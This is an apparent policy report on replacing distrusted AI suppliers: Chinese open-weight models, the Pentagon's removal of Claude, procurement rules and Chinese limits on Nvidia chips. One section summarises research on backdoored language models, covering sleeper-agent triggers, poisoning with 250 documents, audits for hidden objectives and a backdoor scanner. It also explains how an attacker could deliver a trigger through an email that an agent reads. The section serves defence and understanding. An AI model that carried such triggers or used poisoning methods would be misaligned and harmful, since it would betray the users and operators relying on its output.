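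| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private software test) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 87 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 75 | 74 | 80 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |

The Chinese models nearly match the best American ones on the public tests but fall far behind on the private one. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not. Many of the public tests are also so easy for current models that scores cluster near the top. V4 Pro is about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind according to CAISI (2026).

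CAISI combines its tests into a single scale on which every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On an easy task, such as sorting letters by department, both would almost always succeed, so the gap would hardly matter. In testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Lohn (2026) described the Chinese strategy as offering free models that are good enough for many applications.

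The lag has since shrunk, at least on offensive cyber tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on these tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's newest model does about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model Anthropic released in June, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

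In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The range is wide partly because DeepSeek charges less for tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes, at $3.48 per million against $4.50, but more for new tokens that it reads, at $1.74 per million against $0.75. Work that consists mostly of reading new documents, such as checking medical records, can therefore cost more on V4 Pro.

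DeepSeek's listed prices are for its hosted service. A hospital that downloads the weights pays for hardware and staff instead, so those prices are little help in estimating its costs.

### Political prompts and insecure code

The House committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. The American security company CrowdStrike published the best-known test in November 2025. Its researchers ran DeepSeek's full R1 model themselves to avoid any filters on the company's service, and asked it to write programs using prompts with and without irrelevant details about the customer.

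In CrowdStrike's tests, about 19% of the programs written by DeepSeek's R1 contained serious flaws when the prompt included no politically sensitive details. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write worse code for such customers. It suggested that the increase in flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

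An increase of eight percentage points is small compared with R1's 19% baseline error rate. A company that installs unreviewed code from R1 has a serious problem whatever the prompt mentions, and ordinary code-scanning tools catch many of the same flaws with or without the increase. Still, the experiment shows that tests with neutral prompts can miss behaviour that depends on who the customer is. A Taiwanese grid operator, for example, should include its own name and location in the prompts it uses to test a model.

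Political slant also depends on language. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI tested it in Chinese, and 7% in English. This matters for a public information service but hardly at all for a program that predicts electricity demand.

### Planting and finding hidden behaviour

A developer, or someone who tampers with a model's training data, could also plant behaviour deliberately. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and in some cases training against it taught the models to hide it better.

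A trigger may be easy to plant in a model. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The experiment does not show that more dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage, would be as easy to plant. But it suggests that an outsider who published poisoned web pages might affect an American model as well as a Chinese one.

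Finding planted behaviour is harder, though researchers have made some progress. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Chinese developers usually publish weights without training data, so someone investigating Kimi would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

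In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that makes a model reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for possible backdoor triggers among them, and checks whether they cause unusual internal activity. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and would have more trouble with one that makes the model write subtly insecure code. Microsoft tested it on models of up to about 14 billion parameters. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that Moonshot gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many.

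Ordinary testing can rule out frequent faults, known attacks and malicious code in the files, but not a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one of every million ordinary prompts. A laboratory that tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A service with 80,000 conversations a day, like Airbnb's, would encounter it about once every 12 days. A competent attacker would choose a phrase that never occurs by chance and send it when needed, for instance in an email the agent reads.

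According to War on the Rocks, planted triggers are hard to detect in any AI model, because models have far too many parameters for people to audit. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted one. The practical defence for users is to limit the damage any model could do. If a model that summarises medical notes has no internet connection and cannot change records, a trigger could make it write a bad summary but not send the notes abroad.

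Cloud companies could do some of the testing for smaller customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to set security-testing practices for cloud providers that run models from developers they have no reason to trust.

### The substitutes

In November 2026 an operator looking for an American open-weight model had weak options. The best one ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the independent ranking that the House committees used, Bot Mutiny reported. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

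Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web.

| Model | Developer's country | Can users download it? | Ability | Price or size |
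|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Yes | Ahead of Ergo on two coding tests | Its predecessor, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Yes | About eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 | $3.48 per million tokens written |
| Ergo | United States | Yes | 65% on Amazon's coding test | A tenth of Opus 5.5's cost |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | No CAISI evaluation | One trillion parameters |
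| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 85% on Amazon's coding test | Ten times Ergo's cost |

Ergo is cheap, but it failed 35% of tasks, more than twice the rate of Opus 5.5. If an engineer has to find and repair each failure, the labour could easily cost more than the model saved.

Ergo and Large 4 have also had less public scrutiny than the Chinese models they might replace. CAISI has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but NIST's website lists none of Ergo or Large 4 among CAISI's work. British operators had the same problem when they replaced Huawei. Testing the substitutes would be much easier this time, because CAISI could download them and run the same tests.

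### Why a hospital or grid operator may need to run a model offline

Laws or contracts may require a hospital to keep patient records on its own premises, and the hospital has to keep working when its internet connection fails. A grid operator usually separates its control systems from the internet, so an assistant that helps engineers restore power after a storm has to run inside the isolated network, and it would be most useful when outside connections were down.

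An operator that downloads a model's weights can also keep using a version it has tested. The developer of a hosted model may retire it or change how it behaves, and a hospital using it for patient summaries would then have to check again that they include every allergy. No supplier can switch off a local copy, which gives a European hospital worried about American policy the same reason to want one as an American hospital worried about Beijing.

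Running the largest models locally takes expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, the setting CAISI used for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 needs about 2,800 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so K3 would need 20 of them, which takes three of the usual eight-chip servers. Mistral Large 4 would just about fit on one server. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which a national grid company can afford and a small hospital probably cannot. The hospital would realistically have to choose among much smaller models, and comparisons of the largest ones would be little help.

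Some closed models can also run offline. Google, for example, has offered its Gemini models on isolated hardware at customers' own sites since 2025. Customers keep their data but still depend on Google's licence and cannot inspect or retrain the weights.

### The proposed federal contract clause

A proposed American rule on buying AI could limit the choice of open models more than any order against a Chinese company. The General Services Administration (GSA) published it in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main objections.

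The hardest problem comes from the rule's flowdown requirements, which a contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Suppose a company wants to sell a federal hospital a search tool for medical records, and the tool uses an open model from a university. The hospital runs everything on its own servers, so the university never sees any government data, but the company would still have to get the university to accept duties about that data. The university has no contract with the company or the government and no reason to accept them, so the company would have to drop the model or take on the duties itself.

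Nvidia argued that this would exclude open publishers from government contracts because they could not meet the requirements. It pointed to a letter in which more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, warned that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They added that open models keep users from being locked in to one provider.

Palantir, whose platform lets customers choose among other companies' models, objected to making the contractor responsible instead. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider accountable for everything a third party's model does. An industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality, stop commercial providers from having people review content, or disclose as many of a model's intermediate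 steps as the clause requires.

These companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models and Palantir would face the liability. Their complaint about flowdown is still sound, because a duty to protect data makes sense only for someone who has the data. Palantir's complaint is weaker. The contractor chooses the model, decides what it can access and earns the money, so it can fairly be held responsible for testing the model and limiting its access, but not for how an unrelated developer trained it.

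The coalition's own principle, that contractors should be responsible only for what they control, suggests a workable division of responsibility. Whoever runs the model would protect the data. The contractor would name the model, test it and report problems. The publisher would have no obligations beyond its existing public disclosures, and an agency that found these insufficient could refuse the model. CAISI could do some of the testing, since it has an agreement with GSA to evaluate AI at the purchasing stage.

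The House committees want to go further than GSA and bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with few waivers. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, for example, already has to remove DeepSeek, and the committees' ban would also rule out Kimi and Qwen. The June flowdown requirements, if made final, would let the hospital use an open American or European model only if its publisher accepted the government's terms. If the publisher did not, the hospital could keep patient records offline only by relying on the few companies that install closed models on customers' own hardware.

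## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, an American model it relied on, after Claude's developer, Anthropic, refused to drop two limits on how the military could use it. This was already under way by the time of the DeepSeek order, which removed a foreign product that agencies probably made little official use of.

### A dispute over terms of use

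American defence and intelligence agencies used Claude from 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted vendor until their dispute. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests mostly on facts that neither side contested.

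Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person directing them. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

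Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave him three days to accept the new term and said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth also raised the possibility of getting Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

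| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users; Hegseth forbids military contractors any business with Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products out within 180 days |
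| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the measures before it until it can rule |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

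### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two laws. One, section 3252 of the defence procurement code, which Congress wrote in 2010, lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Hegseth used a provision of that Act that lets the head of an agency act without the council that recommends wider orders, and only the appeals court in Washington can review such a decision.

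| | California court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Designation it reviewed | Under section 3252 | Under the 2018 Act |
| Other measures it reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and agencies' own cut-offs | None |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who manipulates a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
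| Advance notice to Anthropic | The Constitution required it | Urgency justified giving it afterwards |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The procedure was also defective. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Instead, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the first working day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Hegseth had also banned contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. As worded, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that no law supported it.

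The appeals court took the opposite view of the 2018 Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two courts can both be right about their statutes. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, because they give different reasons for the same decision.

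Together, the rulings leave Claude barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them, but other agencies may buy it. MeriTalk described much the same situation in April.

### Could Anthropic interfere with a military operation?

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The media identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

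Anthropic rebutted the claim about mid-operation interference with undisputed evidence that, once it hands over the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. In that respect Claude Gov was closer to downloaded weights than to a chatbot on the supplier's servers. The government then told the court that its true concern was not access to deployed models but that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivering it.

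That worry is more serious, since any supplier's updates raise it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it. The appeals court answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are sound. The Pentagon can reject a version it distrusts, but it is then left with an ageing model, and testing cannot rule out a rare hidden trigger.

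But the same worry applies to every AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. According to the government, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

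The government's most practical complaint was that Claude refused some requests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract, but developers also train models to decline certain requests. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case in 2025, a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during an operation can keep an analyst from continuing, whatever the reason for it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

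That is a good reason to choose another model but a weaker one to call the supplier a security threat. Some of the government's conduct suggests that it did not see Anthropic as one. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A signed contract would not have stopped Anthropic from tampering with a future version, so the email is hard to reconcile with the risk the government later described. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential.

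The Pentagon's use of Claude for up to six months after labelling it dangerous, which critics also called a contradiction, is less telling. Britain did the same with Huawei's equipment for years, because sudden removal carries risks of its own.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act too broadly. Because the Act lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

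She also described what the ruling would mean for any company that replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning is persuasive because nearly every commercial AI model refuses some requests. If training a model to refuse can count as manipulation, the Secretary could threaten almost any AI supplier with that designation during a contract negotiation.

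The government's defenders can reply that the Secretary still has to find a real risk to national security and consider milder measures, and that a court can review the decision. In this case, the court's review was not demanding. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude, and it treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless because Anthropic had since argued its case and lost.

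Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, before the court had decided whether to take the case, Morse predicted that it would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A win for Anthropic would probably not bring Claude back, because the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. It would matter more to contractors that use Claude and to other AI companies negotiating their terms.

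### Days for a chatbot, months for an embedded model

Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended it on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The speed caused problems where staff had built work around the model. On 2 March, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

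정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article based on a BBC report, says that Claude's presence in several Pentagon systems delayed its removal. According to the article, staff used Claude for research and intelligence analysis, and the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, used it to sort and analyse intelligence.

Three months into the 180 days, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). More than four months after the Pentagon's order, contractors were evidently still working out where Claude was in use.

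The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline. On 11 September, nine days after it passed, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. If it stopped that day, removal took 213 days and was 33 days late. The Korean article puts the delay at about two months, but the dates better fit the delay of more than a month reported in Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

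The lawsuits probably explain little of the delay. The California injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch to other suppliers, and the appeals court left the other designation in force throughout. Contractors may have hesitated, though, because they could not know which restrictions would survive. Early on, the law firm Polsinelli advised them to list every use of Claude and make contingency plans, but noted that no binding order yet required them to stop using it.

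The California ruling does not describe any formal exceptions to the removal order, but it mentions April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adding an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude. The ruling does not explain the basis for the reported deployment.

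### Testing the replacements

Each new version of Claude had to pass security tests and evaluations by cloud companies and the Pentagon before anyone could use it in operations. Testers gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier results and human answers. A replacement presumably has to go through the same process for each use.

Both the supplier and the model need approval. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months, so a company starting the process from scratch could not have replaced Anthropic in 180 days. Hegseth could set a short deadline because, as he told Amodei, the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

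On 31 August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This gave ordinary staff more choice, but talks about putting Claude on that portal had failed, so the additions did not replace Claude in classified systems. For those systems, the Pentagon moved to frontier models tuned for military use. Tuning can make a model refuse less and suit its task better, but it also means that test results for the commercial version no longer fully apply.

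There is little evidence of how the replacements compare with Claude. Hegseth himself praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February. The Korean article says that the military's use of OpenAI's tools has grown, but this is weak evidence of their quality, because staff had lost one of the main alternatives. Running the same tests on Claude and its replacements would give the best evidence. The Pentagon should have most of what it needs to do this, since it tested Claude before each deployment.

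Replacing Claude also leaves open the question that started the dispute, which is whether AI models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its limit on these weapons because it thought Claude would make fatal mistakes. Another supplier's agreement to "any lawful use" does not make its model more reliable, so the Pentagon now depends more on its own tests to find out what a model cannot safely do.

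### What the switch cost

The California ruling contains no figure for what the Pentagon spent on replacing Claude. Its figures come from Anthropic, which expected to lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026, if all the measures took effect. Anthropic made this forecast while seeking an injunction, which then prevented part of the loss. In April the appeals court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

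Contractors bore some of the cost. Their trade associations told the California court that companies had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon work. Contractors also did not know what the rules required when Claude had helped to write something already in a product. The phrase "developed using" in the DeepSeek order raises the same problem. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

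Most of these costs are staff time spent finding each use of Claude, rewriting prompts, repeating tests and retraining people. They are spread across many offices and firms and are hard to separate from work that would have happened anyway. Much more is known about what rural carriers spent replacing Huawei equipment, because they had to send invoices to the FCC.

### What made the switch possible

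Seven months is short by telecoms standards, but close to DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for an embedded model. Two estimates from such different organisations are thin evidence, but they suggest that planners should allow at least six months for a model inside a working system, even when the president gives the order.

The Pentagon also had advantages that other users may lack. Large suppliers were ready to compete for the work. Anthropic had offered to help with the change and could not have switched off the deployed models, so Claude kept running while engineers prepared the replacements. A hospital that suddenly lost a hosted model would have to do the same testing of a replacement with no working system in the meantime.

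An organisation could switch models faster if it kept a second one tested for its most important uses. It would have to pay for two sets of tests and update both whenever either model changed, which is reasonable for intelligence analysis or emergency care but probably wasteful for drafting emails. Keeping a list of which products contain which model is much cheaper. The Air Force laboratory's contractors would have had less to do in July if their contracts had required such a list.

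The Pentagon could also have settled the terms earlier. Anthropic's two limits were in place for about two years while the department cleared the company, praised the model and built it into classified work. A buyer that needs a model without such limits can say so before signing and test for unwanted refusals before staff depend on the answers.

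## AI chips and data-centre equipment: exclusions in China and the United States

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could choose among several American models. A government that distrusts the chips that run the models has fewer alternatives. China faced this problem in July 2025, when it began pushing its companies away from Nvidia, the American designer of the processors most AI developers use. Nvidia estimated that it held 95% of China's AI chip market in 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

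### From a summons to an order

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks", fearing that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

The regulator's statement, translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, gave two grounds: American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology, and American AI experts had said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down was mature. The first was true, as members of both parties had introduced a bill to require tracking technology in May. For the second, the regulator named no expert and published no technical evidence.

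Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noting that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar also use its chips. Nvidia therefore has a good commercial reason not to build one. But someone else could tamper with its chips without its knowledge. The NSA tampered with Cisco's routers, and there is no sign that Cisco agreed to it.

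Over the next few weeks Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, with the strongest advice against using it for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). In September the regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips (Bloomberg Government, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025). The *Financial Times* first described this as a ban on all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all" (Bloomberg Government, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips*, 2025).

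The strongest measure was reported in November 2025, when two people told Reuters that Chinese regulators had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

This order is the closest Chinese counterpart to rip and replace, though it probably led to the removal of few chips. Builders usually install servers late, after the power and cooling, so a data centre that is 30% complete has few chips to remove. The order mainly changed what new projects could buy. Like Britain's early ban on new Huawei 5G equipment, it spared the equipment that would have cost most to replace.

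The order's reach is uncertain. The sources did not say which regulator had issued it or whether it applied nationwide. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, and AI data-centre projects have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. At least one developer, in a northwestern province, put a project on hold. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force, but its editors have not updated the entry since the day the news broke.

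A year later, Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over $3 billion designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Some belonged to universities or to ventures that local governments backed. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead, so it doesn't measure how many chips arrived. Even so, the projects are hard to reconcile with a strict national ban.

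### Two governments limiting one supply

American export controls restrict sales of the same chips. They are meant to slow Chinese AI, while China's rules are meant to end its dependence on American technology. A Chinese company needs both governments' permission to buy the chips.

| Date | American limits on selling | Chinese limits on buying |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First controls on Nvidia's advanced chips | None |
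| April 2025 | Licence requirement stops H20 sales | None |
| July–September 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Summons, notices against the H20, halt to RTX Pro 6000D orders |
| November 2025 | Most advanced chips still barred | Reported order on state-funded data centres |
| December 2025 – May 2026 | Government permits sales of the more powerful H200, then approves ten Chinese buyers | Large imports withheld |
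| July–August 2026 | Licences continue | Limited H200 purchases, case by case |
| November 2026 | New rule on remote access to chips | Large imports still withheld |

Beijing tended to impose restrictions after Washington eased its own. This pattern is consistent with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, but it is weak evidence on its own, because Beijing had nothing to forbid while Washington was blocking the sales.

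China loosened its limits on buying chips in July 2026. Companies could apply to buy Nvidia H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of chips for training models and had not given up on self-sufficiency. Officials wanted companies to keep using Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

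Beijing sensibly allowed American chips for training rather than inference, because the immediate harm would be smaller if supply were cut off. A hospital or a bank depends on inference every day, whereas an interrupted training run only delays the next model.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. By early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, three times the reported limit, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000, about three times its price a year earlier. Both governments' limits raise that price, so it doesn't measure the cost of the Chinese exclusion alone.

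Chinese companies could also use American chips abroad. Most of each company's H200 allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The United States restricted this access on 19 November 2026. Data centres in other countries now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

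Within two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The immediate cause was an American rule; sixteen months of Chinese pressure had not ended their demand for Nvidia's products.

Beijing may formalise its own limits on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 it was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the core technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). That would cap foreign suppliers at 20%, compared with the 35% cap that Britain briefly placed on Huawei.

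### How Huawei's chips compare

The main substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. The table compares the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, with three from Nvidia. The 910C figures are April 2025 estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Nvidia figures are the company's own. Speed is the theoretical peak in trillions of calculations per second, using the 16-bit numbers common in training.

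| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 780 | 148 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 96 | 141 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

The 910C was far faster than the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately slowed, but about a fifth slower than the H200. It was less than a third as fast as the B200, which American companies were then installing. Even the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits inference because a model has to read its weights again for every word it generates.

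Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910Cs and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, reaches about 300 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second), compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip system. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per calculation. China has plenty of power, so this is less of a problem there than in a country where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

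The roadmap that Huawei published in September 2025 gave its next chip, the Ascend 950, a speed of one petaflop with 8-bit numbers, about half the H200's. The improvements were in other areas, including faster links between chips and support for number formats that developers increasingly use.

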